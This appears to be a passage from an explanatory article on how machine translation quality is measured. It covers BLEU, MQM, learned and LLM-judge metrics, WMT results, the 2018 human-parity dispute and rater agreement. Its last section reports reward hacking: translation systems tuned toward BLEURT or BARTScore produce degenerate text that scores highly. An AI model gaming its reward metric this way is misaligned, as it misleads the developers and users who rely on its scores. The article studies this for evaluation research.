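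- The text is one word shorter than the reference, so BP = e^(1 − 7/6) ≈ 0.846.
- BLEU = 0.846 × √(1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.76.

The safe translation "this medicine is forbidden to the patient" does much worse:

- Only "this", "the" and "patient" occur in the reference, so p₁ = 3/7 ≈ 0.429.
- Of the six word pairs, only "the patient" occurs there, so p₂ = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.
- The lengths are equal, so BP = 1.
- BLEU = 1 × √(0.429 × 0.167) ≈ 0.27.

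Two other acceptable translations fall on either side of the dangerous one:

| Machine's text | Words matched | Pairs matched | BP | BLEU (N = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient must not take this medicine | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.85 |
| **the patient must take this drug** | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| the patient is not to take this medication | 5/8 | 2/7 | 1 | 0.42 |
| this medicine is forbidden to the patient | 3/7 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.27 |

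The dangerous version scores higher than two correct ones because BLEU measures precision. The calculation starts from the words the machine wrote, so it doesn't directly check for the missing "not". The omission loses credit for one word pair and adds a small length penalty, whereas a paraphrase loses credit for every word the reference translator didn't choose.

In practice, researchers use runs of up to four words. Neither example sentence shares a four-word run with the reference, so both would score zero. Software usually avoids this by replacing a zero count with a small positive value. With a common version of this fix, the dangerous sentence scores about 0.43 and the safe one about 0.15. Adding the safe sentence as a second reference would raise its score to 1, but the dangerous one would still score 0.76 in the two-word version.

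BLEU was designed to score whole test sets, where the program pools the counts from thousands of sentences and a translator's unusual choices matter less. This is a reasonable way to find out which of two systems is generally better. It doesn't help the hospital, because one missing "not" in a thousand sentences barely changes the score.

Several later metrics still compare a translation with a reference but accept looser matches. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so a correct word with the wrong ending gets partial credit. The version without "not" still has 26 of the reference's 29 letters. BERTScore and YiSi-1 use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each word in its context, so "drug" and "medicine" can count as nearly the same. All of these metrics score a translation by how closely it resembles what a particular translator wrote.

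### Marking errors

Human evaluators can read the source text as well. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each faulty passage, name the kind of error, and say how serious it is. Nobody gives an overall mark. A formula turns the list of errors into a score, and the weights that WMT (2025) used were:

- 0.1 points off for a minor punctuation error
- 1 point off for any other minor error
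- 5 points off for a major error
- a fixed score of −25 for a segment that the system left untranslated. (A segment is the unit that evaluators score, from one sentence to a paragraph.)

A good translation is therefore one with few errors, and its score is the sum of their penalties. The version without "not" contains one major error and scores −5. A version that forbids the medicine but has five slightly awkward phrases also scores −5. MQM evaluators can call an error critical, which would suit a potentially fatal mistake, but WMT counted critical errors as major ones. Oddly, a long paragraph with six major errors scores −30, which is lower than the score for not translating it at all.

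A newer scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the error marking but drops the scoring formula. Evaluators mark minor and major errors without naming their kind, then set a slider between 0 and 100. The guidelines describe 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". An evaluator who thinks a missing "not" ruins the whole warning can give it a 0, which no sum of error points would do. The drawback is that evaluators now use personal judgement to turn errors into a score. In the 2026 competition, WMT had evaluators do this with three systems' outputs shown side by side.

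Missing words are hard to record in any scheme of this kind. In the 2026 task for programs that detect errors, the programs mark only the translation, where a missing word can't be marked. WMT (2026) therefore added a separate field for reporting an omission as minor or major. The missing "not" clearly fits its definition of a major error, one that "confuses meaning, misrepresents the source, or violates the message". WMT calculates a score from a program's error list by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. If an omission counts like any other major error, the dangerous warning gets 90 out of 100.

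### Predicting what people would say

Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers train neural networks to predict its results. One of the best-known learned metrics is COMET. Its 2022 version turns the source text, the machine's translation and the reference into embeddings, and a further part of the network combines these into a single score s. During training, the developers adjust the network so that its scores come close to the human ratings h in K examples, by minimising the average squared difference:

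$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k - h_k\big)^2$$

According to Lavie and colleagues, the ratings came mainly from WMT competitions between 2017 and 2019. A related metric, CometKiwi, uses the same data but doesn't need a reference translation.

Google's MetricX-25 follows the same idea on a larger scale. It starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and is trained on human ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023. The first training stage uses overall ratings, adjusted to make strict and lenient raters comparable. For example, if a rater's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, an 80 from that rater becomes +1. The second stage mixes unadjusted overall ratings with MQM scores on a common scale from 0 to 25. Each example is labeled with its rating type so that the finished metric can predict either.

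A learned metric scores a translation by predicting how highly past raters would have rated it. This improves on counting shared words because a network that has seen enough examples can learn that "forbidden to" and "must not" mean the same, and that a word as short as "not" can matter a lot, although nothing in the formula guarantees this. The network can also learn that translations into some languages usually get low ratings. Lavie and colleagues point out that trained metrics are therefore likely to mark down translations into those languages, and that they do worse on kinds of text that were missing from their training data.

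### Asking a language model

The newest approach needs no training on ratings. A researcher gives a language model instructions, the source text and the translation, and asks for a score. For the 2025 competition, the organisers gave 12 general-purpose models the same prompt, which was modelled on ESA and contained no worked examples.

Other entrants broke the judgement into steps. One prompted a Gemma model for seven separate scores from 0 to 10, on aspects such as "accuracy and completeness", before asking for an overall score from 0 to 100. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) runs each translation through GPT-4.1-mini three times, merges the errors from the three passes, and computes the score from those that remain. TransRubric, which Tencent's Hunyuan team presents in *Hy-MT3* (2026), also gives the model the user's instructions for the translation,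 so failing to use required terminology counts as an error. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues get a score, MQM errors and suggested corrections in one pass from small open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and report that these models match human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

A prompted judge's definition of a good translation comes partly from the prompt and partly from what the model has learned about the word "translation". The definition is easy to change by editing the prompt. For example, a hospital could add that any error about dosage or permission makes the score zero. But the definition is also hard to inspect, because nobody can list what the model has learned.

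Ratings from such judges have also started to replace human ratings as training data. In preliminary experiments for *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere trained a model on human labels alone to find and score translation errors, but it was only marginally better than the baseline. Cohere suspected that the human labels were inconsistent and switched to labels from a strong language model, so a good translation became one that the language model would rate highly.

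### How well the scores match human ratings

WMT tests how well metrics identify the better of two translation systems over a whole test set (the system level) and the better of two translations of the same passage (the segment level). The hospital needs a segment-level judgement because it has one warning and two candidate translations.

For the system level, the 2025 competition used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value, p^h, for the claim that one system is better than the other. The same test on the metric's scores gives p^m. The result is

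$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over all pairs of } \left(1 - |p^h - p^m|\right)$$

If the human ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the metric scores 0.72 for that pair. If the metric instead gives 0.95, because it puts the systems in the opposite order, it scores only 0.07. Guessing scores about 0.5. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs that the metric orders the same way as the human rater, including ties.

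The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs. Thirteen were from English, into Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Chinese, Italian and Korean. The others were Czech to German, Czech to Ukrainian, and Japanese to Chinese. These are some of the averages that Lavie and colleagues report for the 14 pairs with reference translations, which leaves out Italian and Maasai:

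| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | embeddings compared with reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | characters shared with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | words shared with reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
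| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control | receives only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were best at ranking translation systems but worse than BLEU at ranking translations of the same passage. The best segment-level metric in the table agreed with the human rater on only 56% of pairs.

The good results for BLEU and chrF were a surprise, because only three years earlier the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) had advised readers to "Stop Using BLEU". Lavie and colleagues have no full explanation. The texts were longer than in previous years and deliberately difficult, and the languages were more varied. Some translation systems had also probably used metrics like COMET in their training. Without those systems, COMET-22 rises to 0.770 at the system level, but this only matches BLEU.

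Metrics that count shared words or characters also depend heavily on the quality of the reference translation. Evaluators rated the English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German references below many of the machine translations. For these pairs, BLEU's agreement with human rankings was 0.151 lower than for pairs with excellent references, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower.

*REBEAL* (2026) deliberately damaged reference translations and checked whether metrics still ranked nine translation systems in the same order. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. But swapped names in the references caused chrF and BERTScore to reverse 8 of the 36 pairs. References in the wrong language changed the learned metrics' rankings but barely affected chrF's.

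The 2026 results look better for language models. *Hy-MT3* reprints the official figures for the eight language pairs to which WMT gave priority, out of 21. The segment-level measure is new. It is a correlation between the score differences that people and the metric assign to competing translations:

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
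| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (gemba-poly) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |

The best language models now lead at both levels, and the top two didn't use a reference. The figures aren't comparable with those for 2025 because the languages and measures changed. Tencent's TransRubric reached 0.920 and 0.744, a small gain at the segment level over Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it uses as its judge. Tencent concludes that all judges based on language models clearly beat conventional metrics, but in the same table the Llama-based judge scores below chrF at both levels, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

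A metric's scale also needs interpretation. In the 2025 data, two systems had to differ by about 3 BLEU points (on a scale from 0 to 100) before there was an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference. For COMET-22, which runs from roughly 0 to 1, the figure was 0.017. Lavie and colleagues find that half a BLEU point, which researchers have often treated as a meaningful improvement, is too small even to be confident that the difference in BLEU itself isn't due to chance.

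### Where metrics are weakest

Automatic metrics hardly work for some languages, and an average across languages does not show this. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compared several metrics with one another before the human evaluation. They agreed least for Bhojpuri (a language of northern India and Nepal), Maasai and Marathi. For English to Bhojpuri, the correlation between xCOMET and a judge based on GPT-4.1 was −0.008, so a high score from one did not indicate a high score from the other, and at least one of them must have been nearly useless for that pair. The organisers used a version of chrF instead for Bhojpuri and Maasai, but could not do so for Marathi because they had no reference translations.

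Some failures in that competition were total. Systems answered in standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, in a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or in Serbian with Latin letters instead of the Cyrillic ones the task required. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could detect translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F-scores in percent, which combine precision and recall as in the comparison of formal meanings:

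| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| Control (source text only) | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic scores are less impressive than they look, because the control in the last row got 76% without ever receiving the translations. It must have done this largely by flagging everything, which would give that score if about 61% of the translations are bad enough to flag. Claude 4 scored barely higher. All the automatic figures are also best cases, because the researchers picked the cut-off for each metric that gave it the highest F-score on these same translations.

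Results for two African languages are similar, though the comparison was small. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) tested three systems for each language. For Fongbe, a language of Benin, human raters gave the best system an average score of 2.20 and the worst 1.03, but BERTScore gave all three between 0.832 and 0.884. BLEU ranked the Fongbe systems in the same order as the human raters, but for Hausa it ranked Claude first, while the raters preferred GPT-4o.

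Metrics are also poor at locating errors, in widely used languages as well as rare ones. In a 2025 test, programs had to mark the faulty characters in each translation, with half credit for marking the right place but giving the wrong severity. The best average F-score among the main entries was 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human rater on 14 of the 16 language pairs. The same entry scored 35% for English to Maasai, where whole passages were often wrong and errors were easy to locate, and 4% for English to Ukrainian, where errors were mostly short and isolated.

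## Do people agree on what a good translation is?

Researchers test each metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, so the evidence for a metric is only as reliable as those ratings. In 2018, a dispute about translations of Chinese news articles showed how much the ratings depend on how researchers collect them. A team at Microsoft reported that its system translated the articles into English as well as professional translators did. Two other teams then showed the same translations to different judges, who mostly found the human translations better.

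### The claim of human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity in two ways. Under the first definition, a machine achieves parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human's. Under the second, it achieves parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give to a test set of machine translations and to the corresponding human translations.

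The first definition is close to what most people would mean by "as good as a human", but it doesn't specify who judges or how many texts they read. The team adopted the second because it can be tested. In Carnap's terms, the second definition is an explication of the first.

Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and rated how accurately the English conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The team then standardised each worker's scores to make strict and lenient raters comparable. On the main sample, Microsoft's best system scored 0.237 and a professional translation 0.220.

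WMT's official reference, another human translation of the same articles, scored only −0.115. The machine tied with one human translation and clearly beat another, so a claim of human parity also depends on which translators the researchers hire.

Hassan and colleagues point out that a system can reach parity and still make errors. They checked 500 of the best system's sentences and found missing words in 5.5% and wrong words in 7.6%.

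### How many ratings the test needs

A test may find no significant difference because the translations are equally good, or because it has too few ratings to detect the difference. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of about 1 and each system gets n independent ratings. The gap between two systems' averages is then significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

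This is 0.39 for 50 ratings, 0.11 for 609 and 0.06 for 1,827. Microsoft's evaluation collected at least 609 ratings per system in one round and at least 1,827 in three rounds combined.

The effect appears in Microsoft's own data. The team included a translation that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. In the second and third rounds, this translation scored 0.07 and 0.09 below Microsoft's best system and counted as equal to it. With all three rounds combined, the gap was 0.10 and the same translation counted as worse.

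The definition makes parity easier to achieve with a smaller test. If the team had stopped at 50 ratings per system, even Sogou, the previous year's best system at WMT, would probably have achieved parity, although it scored 0.31 below the professional translation. An equivalence test would avoid this problem because it requires researchers to decide first how large a gap would matter, then show that the real gap is smaller.

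Microsoft's evaluation collected many ratings for its field, but the choice of sentences affected the result. On three further samples, the professional translation scored 0.035, 0.104 and 0.075 above the system that had done best on the first sample. Each sample on its own counted as a tie. The average gap across the three is about 0.07, slightly more than the 0.064 that the formula requires for significance with their combined ratings. Hassan and colleagues didn't combine different samples because this might distort the standardised scores. Including the first sample would also reduce the gap to about 0.03, which isn't significant.

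### The same translations with other judges

For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) recruited professional translators with almost 14 years' experience on average. The translators compared the professional version and Microsoft's version side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four judged adequacy with the Chinese text in view, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each rated both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged eight sentences.

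| Question | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | none |
| Adequacy | whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | human |
| Fluency | single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | human |
| Fluency | whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | human |

When the professionals judged single sentences, they, like the crowd workers, found no significant difference in adequacy between the human and machine translations. They preferred the human translation only when they could read whole articles. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who sees only one of these sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

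The adequacy result is weaker than it looks in the table. One of the four raters preferred the machine's articles by 26 to 24, and the statistical test assumes that two raters' verdicts on the same article are independent. The fluency result for whole articles is much clearer, since raters chose the human version 99 times and the machine's 44 times.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, looked at where the Chinese text in Microsoft's test set came from. Half of it was English news that WMT's translators had put into Chinese, and the machine then translated it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so this half should be easier for a machine. The half originally written in Chinese did contain 13% more distinct words for the same length of text.

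Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the professional version, Microsoft's version and Google's version of each sentence. They worked through the articles in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after the current one, although they didn't judge articles as wholes. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores that are higher for translations that win more comparisons:

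| Raters | Original language | Human | Microsoft | Google | Human significantly ahead of Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 | yes |
| All five | English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 | no |
| Professionals | Chinese | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 | yes |
| Researchers | Chinese | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 | no |

The machine has achieved parity by Microsoft's definition if the researchers judge it, but not if the professionals do. Too few ratings can't explain the difference, because the researchers made more comparisons than the professionals (2,088 against 1,785). But the groups also differed in native language, as all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English. Two professionals are also too few to represent their profession.

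Stronger evidence suggests that the text's original language affected the ratings. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the original scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers, using only the sentences first written in Chinese, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the machine's.

The two teams later published a joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which attributes the finding of parity to weaknesses in an evaluation design that the field then considered best practice. It also reports that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's. In earlier work it cites, which covered 11 languages, crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little in them.

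### Parity in 2026

Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately, which was a weakness when it translated whole articles. Newer systems need not have this weakness, because a language model can read the entire article before it translates a term such as the name of an app.

How machine translation compares with human translation now varies by language. For three language pairs in WMT's 2025 competition, many of the machine translations beat the human reference, though this may partly reflect poor references. Some researchers think machines now match lay translators, which is a lower bar than the professionals in Microsoft's comparison.

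A small study shows how much agreement about translations can differ between two languages. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, used Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to translate 30 English sentences into Spanish and 30 into Urdu. Three bilingual specialists per language answered yes, no or unsure to whether each translation preserved the important meaning of the source. Under the guidelines, they were to accept minor faults of style and reject any error of meaning that could mislead a reader.

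The majority accepted 24 of the 30 Spanish translations and none of the Urdu ones. Much stronger models exist, so the result is little evidence of how good the best machine translation into Urdu is. But it shows that a claim that machine translation is as good as human translation needs to specify the language.

The question works well for the hospital warning, since a version without "not" fails and a clumsy version that still forbids the medicine passes. It is less helpful for "should not", because the specialists have to decide for themselves whether the weaker wording could mislead a reader. The majority verdicts also hide disagreement, because three people answering yes or no always produce a majority, and a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

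### How often raters agree

If raters often choose the same answer, they may still agree on many items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

P(A) is the share of items on which two raters agree, and P(E) is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study judged the adequacy of whole articles, they gave the same answer 49% of the time. About 42% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.13.

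Raters agree more often when the question is narrower. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) showed annotators an English text with two French translations and asked which was more literal. The guidelines defined a more literal translation as one that follows the source's grammar and vocabulary more closely, word for word. The annotators, who were the researchers and their colleagues, didn't know which translations came from machines.

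| Judgement | Raters | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better adequacy, single sentences | professionals | 50% | 0.14 |
| Better adequacy, whole articles | professionals | 49% | 0.13 |
| Better fluency, single sentences | professionals | 45% | 0.13 |
| Better fluency, whole articles | professionals | 55% | 0.32 |
| Ranking of three translations | professionals | not given | 0.25 |
| Ranking of three translations | researchers | not given | 0.13 |
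| More literal translation | researchers and colleagues | 75% | 0.53 |

The languages and texts differ, so the wording of the question may not be the only reason the figure in the last row is higher. A literal translation isn't necessarily a good one. "J'ai d'autres poissons à frire" follows "I have other fish to fry" word for word, but a French reader will think it's about cooking fish.

Low agreement between raters makes it easy for a metric to look as good as a person, because the metric's agreement with one rater is usually compared with a second rater's. A program that always answered "the human translation is better", without reading anything, would match 52% of the professionals' verdicts on the adequacy of whole articles, while the professionals matched one another on 49%. Using kappa makes this problem visible, because a program that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of 0.

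A metric that does use the texts can predict one rater's scores better than a second rater does and still be far from reliable. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.25. Each rater's correlation with the true quality is then √0.25, or 0.5. A metric whose correlation with the true quality is 0.6 will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with either rater, which is higher than the 0.25 between the two raters. But the average of ten such raters would have a correlation of about 0.88 with the true quality, well above the metric's 0.6.

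Marmonier and colleagues make the stronger claim that automatic measures like theirs are probably better than people at detecting literalness consistently. When they went back to the cases on which annotators had disagreed, the measures' results fitted the structural definition and convinced the annotator. The claim is plausible for a property that the guidelines define by grammar and vocabulary. But the annotators had seen the measures' results when they reconsidered, which may have influenced them. On a sample of 436 pairs, the best measure's correlation with the human judgements was 0.59.

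### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. To detect this, Läubli and colleagues added decoys, shuffling most of the words in one of the two translations. After the team replaced one rater who did badly on the decoys, the raters missed only 1 of 40 among the articles and 5 of 128 among the sentences, and each time they called it a tie rather than preferring the shuffled version. They were evidently reading the texts, yet they still disagreed on about half of the real ones. Better instructions won't help raters who aren't reading, but decoys and repeated questions can identify them.

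Careful raters can also apply different standards. One of the professionals declared no ties among 50 articles, while another declared 15. Läubli and colleagues hadn't told the raters how serious each kind of error was, and suspect that the raters had different ideas of what makes a translation better. One rater might forgive an awkward sentence but not a wrong date, and another might do the opposite.

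Better instructions should help most with this kind of disagreement. A hospital could tell its raters that any error about who may take a medicine outweighs all faults of style. Professional training may have a similar effect, which would explain why the professionals in Toral and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than the researchers did. Bao and Carpuat chose language specialists over crowd workers, citing *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation by Freitag, Foster and colleagues, as evidence that experts who analyse errors judge translations more reliably than non-specialists.

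Instructions don't guarantee agreement, though. Toral and colleagues gave their raters an exact rule for ranking translations of equal quality, and the professionals' kappa was still only 0.25. Bao and Carpuat asked GPT-5.2 to find errors in the reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written out while translating, and told it not to count minor rephrasing or matters of style. For Spanish, it reported 58 errors, but the specialists confirmed only half of them. Some of the others were reasonable choices of wording, or were errors only under grammatical rules stricter than a native speaker would apply.

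In other cases, neither the source text nor the instructions determine the answer. GPT-5.2 also objected to how the model had understood "garage", which in the English sentence could have meant either a repair workshop or a place to park. Two competent translators could read that sentence with equal care, apply the same standards and choose different Spanish words.

Even the narrow question of which translation is more literal sometimes has no definite answer. Take the sentence "She gave up smoking last year". "L'année dernière, elle a renoncé à fumer" stays close to the English words but moves "last year" to the front. "Elle a arrêté la cigarette l'année dernière" keeps the English order but replaces "smoking" with "the cigarette". The guidelines ask annotators to consider both grammar and vocabulary, but annotators would need another rule to decide which matters more here.

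Someone can always add such a rule, or supply the missing fact. If the hospital says that its warning is for a leaflet, the raters can agree on "patients" instead of "the patient", because the hospital has made a choice that the French sentence left open. If nobody has made that choice and competent translators are evenly split between two versions, hiring more raters will only give a more precise measurement of the split.

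## What happens when a system is trained to raise the score?

Researchers usually test a metric on existing translations, but developers also use metrics to make systems produce higher-scoring ones. The score then serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Raising a proxy until it no longer tracks what it stood for is over-optimisation, often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A metric can do well in the usual tests and still fail in this use, because a system that searches for high scores also finds translations that the metric scores too highly.

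### Picking the highest score

Suppose a system produces many candidate translations of one sentence, and the metric's score M for each is its true quality Q plus an error E:

$$M = Q + E$$

Let quality Q and error E be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.71. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 20 candidates, that translation scores 2.6 on average, of which 1.3 is quality and 1.3 is error. The translation has improved, but only half as much as the score.

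Real errors can be less well behaved. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a dud, a terrible translation (Q = −4) that the metric overrates by 12, so that it scores 8. Duds hardly affect a test on randomly chosen translations, where the correlation only falls to 0.67. Their effect on the winning candidate depends on how many candidates the developer tries:

| Candidates | Winner's average quality, no duds | Winner's average quality, with duds | Winner's average score, with duds |
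|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −1.7 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −4.0 | 8.0 |

With duds, quality improves at first and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. A developer who looks only at the score can't tell when to stop training.

### Choosing among candidates

The simplest way to optimize translations for a metric is reranking. The system generates several translations, a metric that needs no reference translation scores each one, and the system outputs the one with the best score.

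Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding extends the idea to metrics that do need a reference. Since no human translation is available at this point, the candidates serve as references for one another:

1. The system generates a set C of candidates, usually by choosing words partly at random.
2. The metric scores one candidate against every candidate in the set, treating each in turn as the reference.
3. The program averages these scores.
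4. It repeats this for the other candidates and outputs the one with the highest average.

If u(h, h′) is the metric's score for h with h′ as the reference, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(h, h')$$

A translation that resembles most of the others is probably a safe choice, but what counts as resemblance depends on the metric. Take three candidates for the hospital warning, and let the metric be the share of a candidate's words that also occur in the reference. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are:

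- "The patient must not take this medicine": 0.86
- "The patient must not take this drug": 0.79
- "The patient must take this medicine": 0.92

The dangerous version scores highest even though the other two contain "not", because this metric, like BLEU, measures precision. An F-score, which also includes recall, gives the three candidates 0.89, 0.81 and 0.85, so the first scores highest.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this effect to look for blind spots in COMET. They drew 100 candidate English translations for each of about 1,000 German sentences, and did the same from English to German. One German sentence said that a musician had left his band in 1970, but the translation that scored highest under COMET said 1980.

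They then checked the numbers in all the winning translations. About 4.4% were wrong when BLEU was the metric and 4.6% with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The figure was 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM scores.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich damaged good translations and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell. Damaging a number, for example by changing one digit, lowered the score by 0.037 points on average. The same kinds of damage to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232, about six times as much. A wrong dose could therefore lower the score less than a spelling mistake. They also noticed some translations that confused positive and negative statements, the error in the hospital warning, but did not count them.

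### Training on the metric

In reinforcement learning, the metric shapes the system itself:

1. The system produces several translations of a training sentence.
2. The metric scores each one, and this score is the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring translations more probable and low-scoring ones less so.
4. The adjusted system translates the next sentences, and the cycle repeats.

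The aim is to raise the expected reward over all training pairs of a source text x and a reference y:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\, r(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the system that training adjusts, ŷ is a possible translation, and r is the metric's score for it.

Reranking can only choose from what the original system produces, so it will almost never select a bad translation that scores well but turns up once in a million outputs. Training can gradually make such a translation more common. Once it has appeared, training makes it slightly more probable, so it appears more often and can be strengthened again.

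In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues took this to its extreme. They tuned small translation systems towards six metrics using minimum risk training, which pursues the same aim with 12 candidates per sentence. One of the metrics was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference and does not use the source text.

Tuning an English–German system this way raised its BLEURT score by 15% but reduced its BLEU score to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced the same German text, a hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, the text differed only in one capital letter. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

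Tuning a German–English system towards BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, led the system to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the many hotel reviews in the training data, which made such sentences easy for the system to produce. Because BLEURT scored these sentences highly, tuning then made the system produce them more often. Training on a learned metric does not always cause this kind of collapse. Yan and colleagues found none with COMET, or with BLEURT when the system translated into English.

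### Recent systems

These experiments used small systems and old metrics. A newer study, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, examines what its title abbreviates, metric interference. This means using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The team had Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, generate 20 candidates per sentence. They compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, in which the model simply writes the most probable next word each time. For English to Chinese, the scores were:

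| Method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each metric gives its highest score to the translations it helped choose. A COMET gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the better-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but here BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF and BLEU fell a lot. chrF and BLEU also penalise good paraphrases, so their falls don't prove that the translations got worse. For the other three language directions in the study, scores on all the learned metrics rose with MBR.

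On about 63% of individual sentences, COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the MBR translation was better or worse than the greedy one. Most of the distortion came from roughly a third of the sentences, where COMET's score rose without a matching rise in chrF. The team found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used one, Prometheus 2, for MBR decoding from Chinese to English. Its average rating of the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

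Interference has also affected competitions. At WMT in 2024, the automatic ranking placed a larger Tower model that used MBR with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but the human ranking did not. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on MetricX and CometKiwi rather than the version of COMET that the system had used, but this did not prevent the error.

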